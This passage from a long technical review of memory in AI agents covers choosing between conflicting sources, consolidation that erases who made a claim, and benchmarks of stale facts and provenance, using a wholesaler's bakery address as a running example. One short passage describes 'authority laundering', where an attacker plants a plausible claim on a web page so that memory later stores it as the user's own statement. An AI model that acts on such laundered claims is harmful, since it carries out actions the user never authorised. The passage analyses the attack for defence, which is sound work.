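The models had more trouble deciding between the sources than reading them. When GPT-5.4 received the same extracted answers from each source as the learned method did, it scored 71.4%, still about nine points behind, so most of the gap came from how it decided between them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and newer models may decide better.

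The learned method did nearly as well with fewer examples. With error-free extraction, it scored 80.9% after training on 50 people and 82.3% after training on all 216. A wholesaler could collect similar examples from its deliveries, since each one that arrives or comes back shows which sources had the right address. However, these examples would cover only the addresses the agent tried. Real sources also change their habits, whereas the biases in the simulation followed fixed rules. When the strength of the biases and the amount of missing data changed after training, accuracy was on average 1.6 points lower than with retraining, and 3.8 points lower in the worst case.

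### What abstention gains and costs

Each method could also skip a question. The learned method skipped when the gap between the probabilities of its top two answers fell below a threshold, which the researchers set using a separate group of people. The language models output an explicit choice to answer or skip.

| Method | Share of questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
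| Best single source for each question | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| Learned error profiles | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with bias description | 95.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with bias description | 99.2% | 70.4% |

The models rarely skipped and gained little when they did. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, never skipped. The difference is partly due to the form of the output, because a yes-or-no statement has no threshold to adjust.

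The accuracy figure doesn't count the correct answers lost by skipping. Out of 100 questions, the learned method gets about 80 right and 20 wrong if it answers them all. If it can skip questions, it gets about 67 right and 11 or 12 wrong. Skipping therefore avoids about 8 mistakes but loses about 13 correct answers, including the one about home cooking. At this threshold, skipping is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is plausible for a medicine or a bank transfer, but less so for a restaurant suggestion.

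### Conflicts that have no right answer

All of these methods assume that a correct answer exists and that the agent should either find it or stay silent. TANGLE, a benchmark that Yang, Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, does not make this assumption. It contains 541 conflicts, each without the information that would settle it. Of these, 193 are conflicts of scope, 121 involve behavior that keeps switching, and 227 are disagreements between sources.

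Each case gives the model 8 to 11 memories about the conflict and its background, six more on related subjects, and an ordinary request for help. In one case, Ethan, a retired accountant, wants a budgeting system. He has tried detailed expense tracking three times, for about three weeks, two weeks and ten days, and each time he went back to checking his bank balance. An agent that follows the latest memory would recommend category budgets, which he used in his last and shortest attempt. A better response would mention the pattern and ask what makes the tracking a burden.

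Since no answer is uniquely correct, two language models scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five points:

- noticing the conflict
- explaining it
- matching confidence to the evidence
- asking for the missing information
- staying faithful to the memories

When sources contradict each other, a response scores 0 for confidence if it states a disputed fact as certain. To get the full 4, it must say what would resolve the dispute and recommend only low-risk steps until then. When two people tested the scoring scheme, they gave the same score 59.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

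Even when given all the relevant memories, the best of the five models scored below 15 out of 20. All five were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it, and each was weakest at asking for the missing information. The gap was widest for behavior that keeps switching, where faithfulness averaged about 3.5, while confidence scored between 0.65 and 1.03 and asking between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on the judge. The models could accurately recount a history of failed attempts and then recommend another attempt without reservation.

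In a second test, a memory system had to build the memories from conversations, and the researchers checked whether what it retrieved still showed the whole conflict.

| Memory system | Cases with the full conflict preserved |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

For contradictory sources, "full" means that memory keeps the competing claims and who made each one. If memory keeps only one claim, the model can write a sensible answer from it but can't detect that another source disagreed. When memory kept the full conflict, models identified and explained it about equally well regardless of which system supplied the memories.

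### Six ways to act on an open conflict

Yang, Xu and colleagues also tried simple rules on TANGLE. They applied "latest wins" to the switching behavior, "majority wins" to the cases that depend on context, and a fixed ranking to the contradictory sources. Every rule always chose one value, even when the evidence didn't justify it. The majority vote was tied in 28.0% of its cases, and in 71.5% the margin was one vote or none. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

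Their alternative lets a model choose among six actions. Applied to the bakery, the choices might look like this:

| Action | What the agent does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Sends the van to Pine Street | The evidence is strong or a mistake is cheap |
| Conditionalize | Answers "Pine Street for goods, Oak Street for invoices" | The person asking knows which condition applies |
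| Clarify | Asks the dispatcher whether this is a delivery or an invoice | The user has the missing information |
| Verify | Checks the address with the bakery | Another person or a record can settle it |
| Defer | Holds the order until somebody confirms the address | A mistake is costly and waiting is not |
| Reversible trial | Routes the van past Pine Street first, with time to go on to Oak Street | Trying one option is informative and easy to undo |

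The model first notes what is uncertain and picks an action, then writes a response that carries it out. It is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. In the ibuprofen case, that means giving no new instruction about the drug until the pediatrician and the daycare have reconciled their records. Whether a source is entitled to authorize an action is a separate question from whether its claim is true.

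Verifying a claim can be better than counting the sources that support it. In one of the cases, a shop owner wants to know whether her bank account is a business account. Two bank employees have told her that it is, but her accountant has given her a printed summary that classifies it as personal. A majority vote would favor the employees' answer, and ranking documents first would favor the summary. Neither method establishes how the bank currently classifies the account, but a written statement from the bank would.

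The two-stage policy improved how well confidence matched the evidence for all three models that used it, but the other results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most clearly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro left out more information relevant to the decision and changed little overall. The benchmark directly rewards hedging and asking questions, so a policy built around them has an advantage there that it may not have with users.

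### Will the agent ask too many questions?

A dispatcher with 300 customers doesn't want a message about every disagreement in the memory. If leaving a conflict open meant asking the dispatcher about it, overwriting the old address might be less bad.

But an open conflict needs attention only when a decision depends on it. The memory can hold both Oak Street and Pine Street for months if nobody orders flour, or if the same van serves both streets. When a decision does depend on the conflict, asking the user is only one of the six possible actions. With no information about the type of conflict, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a reversible trial in 68% of the cases with switching behavior, a conditional answer in 52% of those that depended on context, and verification in 74% of those with contradictory sources. Everyday requests should need fewer interventions than the TANGLE cases, which all contain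 a conflict that the memories can't settle.

These figures don't fully answer the objection. Verification often requires the user to make the phone call, which is hardly less work than answering a question. The learned method in the test with five sources skipped 22% of the questions, and it would have answered about three in five of those correctly. An agent that messaged the user every time it skipped a question would be tiresome, and most of its messages would be unnecessary. Neither benchmark measures how much interruption people tolerate, but both show that current models too rarely skip questions or ask for what they need.

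A simple calculation can keep the number of questions down. Let *p* be the probability that the preferred answer is right, *L* the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong, and *q* the cost of asking. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*.

Suppose sending a van to the wrong address costs €60 and calling the bakery costs €5 in staff time. If the agent is 80% sure of Pine Street, the expected loss from sending the van there is €12, which is more than the cost of a call, so the agent should have somebody call. Above about 92%, it should send the van. For a leaflet that costs €1 to resend, a call is never worthwhile because it costs more than the mistake. The calculation needs probabilities that match how often the agent is right, so a method with a tested record is preferable to a model's stated confidence.

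Asking a question is also easier to justify when the reply serves more than one decision. The owner's explanation of 15 March, for example, covers both the next delivery and the month's invoice, so neither needs another call.

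## Summarizing memories without losing who said what

The rules for choosing between sources work only if the memory shows which source made each claim. Consolidation can erase that information while keeping every address. On the evening of 12 March, the wholesaler's agent has the owner's message and the directory's listing, which both give 14 Oak Street. A background process then rewrites them into shorter notes.

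### How a listing becomes an address

| Step | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up the bakery | "Miller & Daughters Bakery, 14 Oak Street. Last edited 2025." |
| A model extracts a claim | The web directory lists the bakery at 14 Oak Street |
| A model shortens the claim | The bakery is at 14 Oak Street |
| A model merges it with the owner's claim | The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street |

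Each step looks reasonable. The date of the last edit isn't about the bakery, later questions will be about the bakery and not the directory, and two sentences with the same content waste space. But the final sentence would be the same if the owner had never written, or if the agent had never opened the directory. If *C* is the consolidation step and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are two such histories, then

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂) = *m*.

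When different histories produce the same summary *m*, a model that receives only *m* cannot work out which history it came from. A more capable model can't either, because the summary no longer contains the details that distinguished them.

People also have to work out where their memories came from, for example whether they saw an event, heard about it or imagined it. Psychologists call this source monitoring. In an influential 1993 account, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that memories usually carry no label of their source, so people judge it from qualities of the memory, such as how much visual detail it contains. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which have to distinguish what they observed from what they inferred. A one-line note has few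 qualities to judge by, but software can attach a label that records its source.

### Authority collapse

The loss matters most when the agent acts on the note. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it **authority collapse** when consolidation keeps a claim but erases the limits its source placed on its use. The claim may well be true. For example, a calendar tool can correctly report that Tuesday at ten is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants a meeting then.

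In their notation, ℓ is the authority label that the source gives a claim, Π(ℓ) is the set of uses the label permits, and Π̂(*m*) is the set of uses that the stored text *m* implies. A false upgrade occurs when

Π̂(*m*) ⊄ Π(ℓ).

If the wholesaler's agent knows that the address came from the directory's listing, it might be justified in mentioning the address or calling the bakery to check it, but not in changing where the van goes. If the summary keeps only "The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street", all three actions seem justified.

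An attacker can exploit this, which Zhan and colleagues call authority laundering. Someone who can edit a web page can add a plausible claim to it, with no hidden instruction, and the attack works if consolidation later stores that claim as something the user said.

### Pairs that differ only in who made the claim

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench to measure authority collapse, using 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. They added seven kinds of claim to each conversation, which gave 350 pairs. Each pair has one version where the user states the claim directly and another where the same claim comes from a tool result or the assistant and the user never adopts it.

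In one pair, the user asks about a cancellation policy. In the authorized version, the user also says "My home city is Asterhaven." In the other version, the user doesn't mention a city, but the tool's reply includes "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven." The rest of the exchange is the same. A consolidator that writes "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases has treated the third-party report as a fact stated by the user.

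The benchmark's policy treats the user's direct statements as authorized, the assistant's statements as attested (somebody asserted them, but they don't establish what the user wants), and tool results as unendorsed. Zhan and colleagues present this as one possible policy. A wholesaler would probably want a separate rule for drivers, whose reports also reach the agent through a tool.

Seven models each consolidated the conversations with seven prompts. The researchers adapted five of the prompts from the memory products Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and wrote the other two themselves. Another model judged the notes without being told which model had written them. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and prompt. The exception was GPT-5.5 with an older Mem0 prompt, which stored none of the 350 claims that lacked the user's backing.

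The prompts used the same output format, which had fields for a sentence and a type, such as "fact" or "preference", but no field for the source. The results therefore show what information is lost in the wording of a note. A product that also stores a link to the original message, as Graphiti does, could still recover the source.

### A dropped claim cannot be upgraded

Averaged over all combinations, the models dropped 74.0% of the claims that lacked the user's backing, upgraded 17.8%, and kept only 8.2% with the source intact. They therefore upgraded more than two-thirds of the claims they kept.

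The published counts allow the same comparison for each prompt.

| Prompt | Claims kept | Upgraded, of all claims | Upgraded, of claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, older version | 8.0% | 7.6% | 95% |
| Researchers' detailed prompt | 17.1% | 16.4% | 96% |
| Researchers' minimal prompt | 25.3% | 21.6% | 85% |
| Letta | 30.2% | 22.0% | 73% |
| Graphiti | 33.2% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Mem0, newer version | 34.2% | 17.1% | 50% |
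| LangMem | 33.9% | 16.0% | 47% |

The older Mem0 prompt has the lowest overall upgrade rate, but only because it kept so little. It limits memories to user and assistant messages, which excludes tool results. LangMem's prompt and the newer Mem0 prompt did better with what they kept. LangMem's includes an instruction to caveat reported or uncertain information, and the newer Mem0 prompt includes one to attribute information correctly. The researchers' detailed prompt, by contrast, forbids provenance metadata.

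Comparisons between models need the same correction. GPT-5.5 upgraded 5.2% of all the claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 30.4%, almost six times as many. Of the claims each model kept, GPT-5.5 upgraded 47% and Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 77%.

Dropping claims to avoid upgrades is risky because it discards information that could later reveal a problem. The consolidators also lost 38.5% of the claims the user had stated directly. If the agent had discarded the driver's message because a driver has no authority over addresses, nobody would have had a reason to call the bakery.

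The error rate also varied with the kind of claim. The models turned 39.1% of third-party reports into facts about the user, and 34.2% of procedures from outside sources into standing rules. They turned only 3.3% of outside suggestions into the user's preferences, perhaps because words like "likes" and "prefers" draw attention to whose preference it is.

### Making the model keep the claim

Zhan and colleagues then tagged the claim in each conversation and instructed the models to store it. With their minimal prompt, the share of unbacked claims that the models kept rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share they upgraded rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When instructed to store claims they had previously omitted, the models upgraded many of them.

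A third version of the prompt added an instruction to preserve the difference between what the user decided, what the assistant suggested, what a tool or third party reported, and what remained uncertain. Retention stayed about the same, at 82.5%, while upgrades fell to 9.9%. For the home city, Gemini 3.1 Pro now wrote, "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven." This adds a few words to each note.

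The instruction worked better for some models than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of the claims and GPT-5.5 upgraded 2.3%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%. The test always paired the instruction with the tags, so it doesn't show how many claims a model would keep with the instruction alone.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the model. Their breakdown supports this for the upgrade rate, where the choice of model accounts for 62.9% of the differences between combinations and the prompt for 21.1%. For the share of claims kept with their source intact, however, the prompt accounts for 65.7% and the model for 19.7%. A developer who cannot change the model can therefore still do a lot to preserve sources by changing the prompt. This matters because models given a note without its source carried out the unauthorized action about half the time.

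### Metadata that disappears in a merge

Storing a source in a separate field protects it from a model's rewording, but not from errors in the program that merges the records. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe such an error in altk-evolve, an open-source library that IBM uses in its products. The library extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges equivalent ones into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from.

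An earlier version of the merging code rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped any other field without raising an error. The lost fields included the support count, which a later stage needed to select guidelines, and a tag that another team relied on. The first version of the counting code also counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice in one merge.

The team responded with a rule that the program enforces and a regression test, which runs after every change to the code to catch the return of an old fault. If guideline *g* has support *s*(*g*) and there were *N* lessons before merging, then

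Σ *s*(*g*) = *N*.

The program reports the total before and after each merge. If the model fails to cover a lesson, the program keeps that lesson unchanged. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 were each based on a single lesson, so the other 47 must have covered the remaining 146.

This test catches lost and duplicated lessons, but it would miss a lesson that the program attached to the wrong guideline, because the total would still be correct. A list of lesson identifiers would be a stronger record than a count because a person could look up and read each lesson.

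A guideline with a high count can still be wrong. One well-supported guideline was to read pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page every time. Somebody had to find and reword the guideline by hand.

Keeping all 191 guidelines raised the share of test tasks that the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed from 79.8% without memory to 89.3%, but increased token use per task by 78%. An earlier prompt that asked for a small set of highly relevant rules produced 12, which raised the score by only 2.9 points. A weaker model did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199 of its own. These results favor merging guidelines without loss and selecting from them later, so the merge must keep each guideline's support count and source.

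### When the agent's own answers become evidence

The agent itself wrote some of the text a consolidator reads. In AuthMem-Bench, when the assistant proposed a lasting choice that the user neither accepted nor repeated, the models recorded it as the user's decision in 13.0% of cases, which was almost half of the cases in which they stored the proposal at all. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tells a dispatcher "The bakery is at 14 Oak Street" and then stores its own answer. The next search finds one more record for Oak Street, even though there is no new evidence for that address.

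In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this loop 150 times in a row. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, so no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, nine of which had one digit of the figure wrong. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, asked a model for the figure, and added the answer to the store. The program never deleted a record.

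Out of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a store of mostly false records, 39 with mostly true records, and 8 in between, so an average over all runs would describe few of them. In the worst runs, more than 99% of the records were false. This was close to the maximum of 159 out of 160, since the one true record could not disappear.

The result depends on how readily a model copies what it retrieves. In a test using 36 real facts from Wikidata, a model that saw only false records repeated the falsehood 71.1% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41.1% of the time for those it knew best. Larger models were also affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false memory store.

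Two defenses did badly. A filter that admitted only answers consistent with the majority left the stores 99.3% false, because it rejected the corrections. Marking the origin of records changed the outcome only when the mark was correlated with whether the record was true. If the agent's answers are right as often as the other records, a record's coming from the agent is no reason to doubt it.

The mark is more useful to software. If each answer keeps links to its parent claims, a program can leave that answer out when it counts the evidence for Oak Street, just as it would leave out a copied directory. Errors from the original sources would remain in the memory, but repeating them in answers wouldn't add to the evidence for them.

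Checking answers early also helps. Adding one verified record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share *f* by *n*/(*n* + 1), a reduction of 9% when the store has ten records and less than 1% when it has 150. In the experiment, the timing of verified answers mattered more than their number.

These figures don't predict how often real memories go wrong, because most agents search by similarity, not at random. When Chen and colleagues used a similarity ranking in stores where one record in ten was false at the start, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points.

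### Separating evidence from claims

Jin and colleagues built MemIR, which stores evidence and claims as different types of record. A *span* is a verbatim piece of the conversation. A *cue*, such as a name or a date, helps the search find things. Only a *claim* can serve as a fact in an answer, and it must cite at least one span. If *S* is the set of spans and sup(*x*) the spans that support record *x*, the rule is

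∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*.

A search may match a span, a cue or a claim. The program then follows the links to related claims and discards any match with no related claims. The answering model receives each selected claim with its evidence and dates. In one example, the search finds an earlier plan for 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m. The model receives the later claim as direct evidence and the earlier one as background.

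MemIR averaged 48.3 on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, while the best of five other systems averaged 40.7. On questions about resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3, compared with 20.6. Both contradiction scores are low, so keeping the evidence apart isn't enough to settle which claim to believe. On LoCoMo questions that require combining several pieces of information, MemIR scored 70.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, while another system scored 74.8.

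Creating the extra records takes more model calls to find names, mark events and write claims, and each question needs another call to select evidence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this overhead but don't measure it.

MemIR also has a weakness that these benchmarks wouldn't expose. Its prompt for writing claims discourages sentences built around "said" or "shared" in favor of the underlying fact. "The driver said the bakery had moved" would become "The bakery has moved", and only the linked span would still contain the driver's remark. The rule about spans guarantees that each claim has a source but doesn't limit what that source can establish, so a directory listing would satisfy it as easily as a message from the owner. Adding the speaker and channel to each claim would mostly fix this, because the program could then apply different rules to listings and owners' messages.

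### Summaries with a way back to the original

Another remedy is to keep the original text available, since summaries lose information. *From Lossy to Verified* describes TierMem, which stores the conversation in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens and links every summary to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, TierMem retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router decides whether they are sufficient. If they are not, TierMem opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches further for up to three rounds.

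In one example, the question is which books Joanna recommended to Nate. The summaries mention that she recommended a fantasy series but leave out the title, so the router sends the question to the original pages.

| Evidence used on LoCoMo | Correct | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, with originals on demand | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
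| Originals every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

The paper reports a 54.1% reduction in input tokens, but this excludes the router's own input. With that included, as in the table, the reduction is about 46%. On LongMemEval, where relevant facts are further apart, summaries alone scored 67.8%, the routed system 75.2% and the originals 80.8%.

On questions that needed the original pages, accuracy was 81.7% when the summaries linked to pages and 77.5% when the system had to search all pages from scratch. The system can also write what it finds back into the summaries, with a link to the page. After two rounds of this on the same set of questions, the average question used 39% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.5%.

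The router is the weak point, since it caught only 71.7% of the questions that the originals could answer but the summaries could not. It works best when something is visibly missing, such as a book title. "The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street" looks like a complete answer to "Where is the bakery?", so the router would probably not open the page, which shows that the address came from an old listing. The benchmarks measure lost details, not lost sources, so they don't show how often this would happen.

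For that reason, leaving a model that reads summaries to decide entirely on its own whether to open the original would be risky. A fixed rule can require the agent to open the original before it changes an address, pays an invoice or gives medical advice, however complete the summary looks.

### Carrying sources through every merge

When a program merges claims *c*₁ to *c*ₖ into a new note *m*, the simplest safe rule is to keep all of their sources:

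src(*m*) = src(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ src(*c*ₖ).

If the owner and the directory both give Oak Street, the merged note has two sources, and someone who later distrusts the directory can see that the owner's message still supports the claim. Software can copy the identifiers with very little computation.

A single list of sources is less useful when a note contains several values. Suppose a summary reads "The bakery moved from Oak Street to Pine Street" and cites the owner and the driver. Both are real sources, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the owner confirmed the move. Each value should therefore link to its own source.

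*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes MHG-Mem, a memory that summarizes observations while keeping track of their sources, for agents that work with images as well as text. It is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. If a shopping agent sees the same backpack on several websites, MHG-Mem keeps each sighting as a separate record and joins them in a group, so grouping two sightings by mistake doesn't destroy either of them. A model then writes a history of, for example, the backpack's price. The history pairs each price with the observation that contained it, and each observation can be traced to the original dialogue and image.

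With the model Qwen3.8-27B, MHG-Mem averaged 73.3 on three benchmarks, ten points above the best of eight other systems. Removing the links from histories to observations lowered the score relatively little, to 71.7. Removing the tool that opens the original dialogue and images lowered it to 69.8. These benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, so they probably understate how useful the links are to someone trying to find out why an answer was wrong.

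MHG-Mem uses a lot of computation to keep track of sources. A model has to extract facts and mentions from every round of conversation, decide which mentions belong together and write the histories. Another model then searches the memory in several steps. Replacing this stepwise search with a single fixed one lowered the average score to 68.2. A wholesaler with text messages and a few hundred addresses could use the linking rule without the rest of the system.

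### A before-and-after test

A developer can use claims from the agent's own logs to test whether a consolidation step preserves sources. For each claim, the developer writes a second version in which a different source says the same thing, then runs the consolidator on both. A person who sees only the resulting notes tries to tell which version each came from. If the notes are indistinguishable, the step has erased the source.

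| Before | Acceptable afterwards | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The directory lists Oak Street, last edited in 2025 | "A directory entry from 2025 lists Oak Street" | "The bakery is on Oak Street" |
| The driver passes on the date of the move from the shop assistant | "The assistant told the driver that the bakery moved on 1 March" | "The driver confirmed the move on 1 March" |
| The agent suggests Friday deliveries and the owner doesn't reply | "The agent suggested Fridays; the owner has not replied" | "The bakery takes deliveries on Fridays" |
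| The owner and the directory both give Oak Street | One note with links to both sources | One note with a support count of 2 and no links |

If the design keeps the source in a separate field and the reader will receive that field, the person should see it too. The results should list dropped claims separately and report upgrades as a share of surviving claims. The count should also include the authorized versions, because otherwise a consolidator that stores almost nothing would pass.

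Software can check the metadata. Every source identifier in the input should appear in the output or in a log of deliberate deletions, and every derived claim should have a parent. It also helps to add a field that isn't defined in the merging code, such as "test_tag", to each input. A program that rebuilds records from a fixed list of fields, as altk-evolve once did, will drop it.

The developer should then run the consolidator on its own output a few times, since a qualification kept in the first rewrite may be lost by the third. With a sample as small as 60 surviving claims, the true upgrade rate could be about 5% even if none of them is upgraded. The test is also worth repeating whenever the model changes, because a prompt that preserves sources with one model may lose them with another.

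## Getting the model to use sources and dates when it recalls a claim

Suppose the memory still links the Pine Street address to the driver, his message and the date of the move after consolidation. On the evening of 12 March, the dispatcher asks where to send tomorrow's flour. A program searches the memory, copies some of the results into a prompt and sends the prompt to the reader, the model that answers. The source and date can disappear at four points in this process.

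| Point | What goes wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The database holds an end date, but the ranking doesn't use it | Compare the ranking with the stored dates |
| Interface | The search function returns the sentence without its date or source | Print the raw result |
| Prompt | The program receives the date but copies only the sentence | Log the finished prompt |
| Reader | The prompt includes the date, but it has no effect on the answer | Change only the date and run the prompt again |

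Software can check the first three by comparing stored records with logged results and prompts. The last needs an experiment, because the model could answer "14 Oak Street" whether or not it used the dates. After their merging code lost metadata, Jayaram and colleagues concluded that every stage must preserve any field that a later stage filters or ranks on. This rule also applies to the path from the database to the prompt.

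### What three memory products return

Murshed tested three memory products on 150 of StaleBench's changing facts. In the table, Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, answered every question using the top five results. It also ran the memory, except in the row that names GLM-4.6, another open model.

| Memory | First result gives only the current value | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
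| Graphiti 0.29.2, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti 0.29.2, valid claims first | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| LangMem 0.0.30 | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem 0.0.30, run by GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 61.3% |
| Similarity search over the original sentences | 46.0% | 57.3% |

Graphiti marked 157 of the 179 superseded claims as no longer valid. However, its default search doesn't apply its validity filter, so it returned valid and invalid claims together, and for 96 of the 150 questions it ranked an invalid claim above a valid one. This search performed worse than a search of the original sentences that used no dates. Sorting the same results to put valid claims first more than doubled the share of questions for which the current value ranked first, without a model call.

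In both versions, Mem0's interface returns the times at which the store created and last updated a memory, but not the period in which the claim holds. A developer can therefore show the model when the address entered the memory, but not when the bakery moved. Version 0.1.118 can update or delete old memories when a new statement arrives, while version 2.0.11 only adds new ones by default, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. A developer who upgraded would lose the updating step without any change to the documented interface.

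A memory can also keep a source link that is wrong. Murshed traced each memory in version 0.1.118 to the statement behind its most recent write. By this measure, the first result was the current version of the fact for 91.3% of the questions, but its text gave the current value for only 57.3%. Many updates had attached the new statement's identifier to a memory and left the old sentence unchanged. For the wholesaler, such a record would give the driver's report of 10 March as the source for Oak Street. With GLM-4.6 running the updates and a broader extraction prompt, both measures were 79.3%. In version 2.0.11, 62% of the returned memories had an identifier that belonged to a different subject. Murshed could not find the cause, and the links were correct in a test with six statements.

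A more capable model can make sources harder to trace, as happened with LangChain's memory library, LangMem. With GLM-4.6, LangMem combined separate statements into career histories. For 72.0% of the questions, the first result named both the current value and an old one. A quarter of these results mentioned years after 2020, although the supplied statements ended in 2020. The model had evidently added information from its training, such as Peter Sagan's later years at TotalEnergies. That addition was true, but no statement in the memory supported it. Some answers that the benchmark counted as wrong may therefore have been correct for a later date.

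Murshed also tried a simple repair on Mem0's output, using a program to identify the subject of the question and keep only the newest memory about it. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 90.0% for version 0.1.118 and from 62.7% to 99.3% for version 2.0.11. The test suits this repair unusually well because the facts arrived in the order in which they became true and nearly every subject had only one fact. On the bakery's record, keeping one memory per subject would delete either the delivery address or the invoice address.

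These figures come from 150 facts and one reader, so small differences between products mean little. They also apply only to the versions tested, and later releases may search or update differently.

### What the reader does when the date is missing

In a separate test, Murshed held the first result fixed and changed only what followed it. Two memories used the same method to find the subject of a question and list its statements, newest first. One overwrote older versions as new ones arrived, and the other kept them. Both returned the same first result for all 468 questions, and that result was current for 98.9% of them. Each reader then received the top five results.

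| Reader | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, year shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, no dates | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.6, year shown | 97.2% | 95.7% |

A developer who measured only the first search result would consider the two memories equally good. But without dates, the old versions lowered one reader's score by 65.6 percentage points and the other's by 29.5. The store already had the year of each statement, and writing it beside the statement closed nearly all of the gap.

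Murshed then built the prompts by hand to find out how much harm one outdated statement does.

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen2.5 14B, no year | Qwen2.5 14B, year | GLM-4.6, no year | GLM-4.6, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 92.5% | 59.2% | 93.8% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 97.0% | 63.7% | 97.2% |
| Outdated only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

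Without years, Qwen2.5 14B mostly answered with whichever version came last. Sorting by date had put the current version first in the search results for 92.5% of the questions, which placed it furthest from the question at the end of the prompt. As a result, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% with ordinary similarity search to 32.9% with sorting. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five results, it rose to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 gained a little from sorting, so the best order depends on the model. In memories that held one version of each fact, reversing the order changed none of Qwen2.5 14B's answers.

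The bottom row shows how strongly an old claim can affect an answer. With no statements in the prompt, GLM-4.6 gave the current value for 24.4% of the facts, presumably from its training. When given an outdated statement, it gave the current value for none of them, even when the statement included its year. A date helps a model choose between two versions of a claim, but these results give no sign that an old date alone stops a model from relying on the only version in its prompt.

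Showing the year takes little effort, but it slightly lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy when the prompt contained only the current statement. It also relies on the stored dates being right. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, sorting by date put the current version first for only 48.4% of the questions, about as often as ordinary similarity search. Overwriting follows the order of arrival, so the wrong timestamps didn't affect it, but it failed in the same way when statements arrived out of order.

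### One obsolete statement

The reader model can give the old value even when the prompt explains how to recognize the new one. Poikarayil and colleagues tested this with 74 questions, each with two sets of four numbered statements. One set contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version. The prompt explained that statements with higher numbers were newer and replaced those with lower numbers.

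| Model | Newest version and three unrelated statements | With one obsolete version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 errors gave the obsolete value. The sets were equally long, so prompt length cannot explain the difference. The larger model repeated the old value much less often, but it also belongs to a newer generation, so the comparison cannot show whether size or generation explains the improvement.

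The benchmark's updates are unusually hard for a model to accept because they are invented, for example that the capital of France is Harare, while the obsolete statements are often true in the real world. Under an earlier prompt that allowed the answer "UNKNOWN", Qwen2.5 7B gave that answer to 46 of the 74 questions even when it received only the newest statement. Part of the harm may therefore come from updates that contradict what the model learned in training. An old address for a local bakery might do less harm, because the model has no prior knowledge of the bakery. But prior knowledge can't explain why Murshed's readers gave different answers when the same two statements swapped places.

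Numbering the statements is therefore a weak safeguard for small models, as the order tags in Qin and Lu's household test also showed. If software has already marked a claim as superseded, it can leave the claim out of the prompt unless the question is about the past.

An agent can fail to use a correct, current claim even when it is in the prompt. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested tool-using agents. In its hardest tasks, one memory system put the latest value in the prompt in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Agents given a clean, complete transcript also failed to use up to half of the facts in tasks that needed several.

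### How models weigh sources and dates

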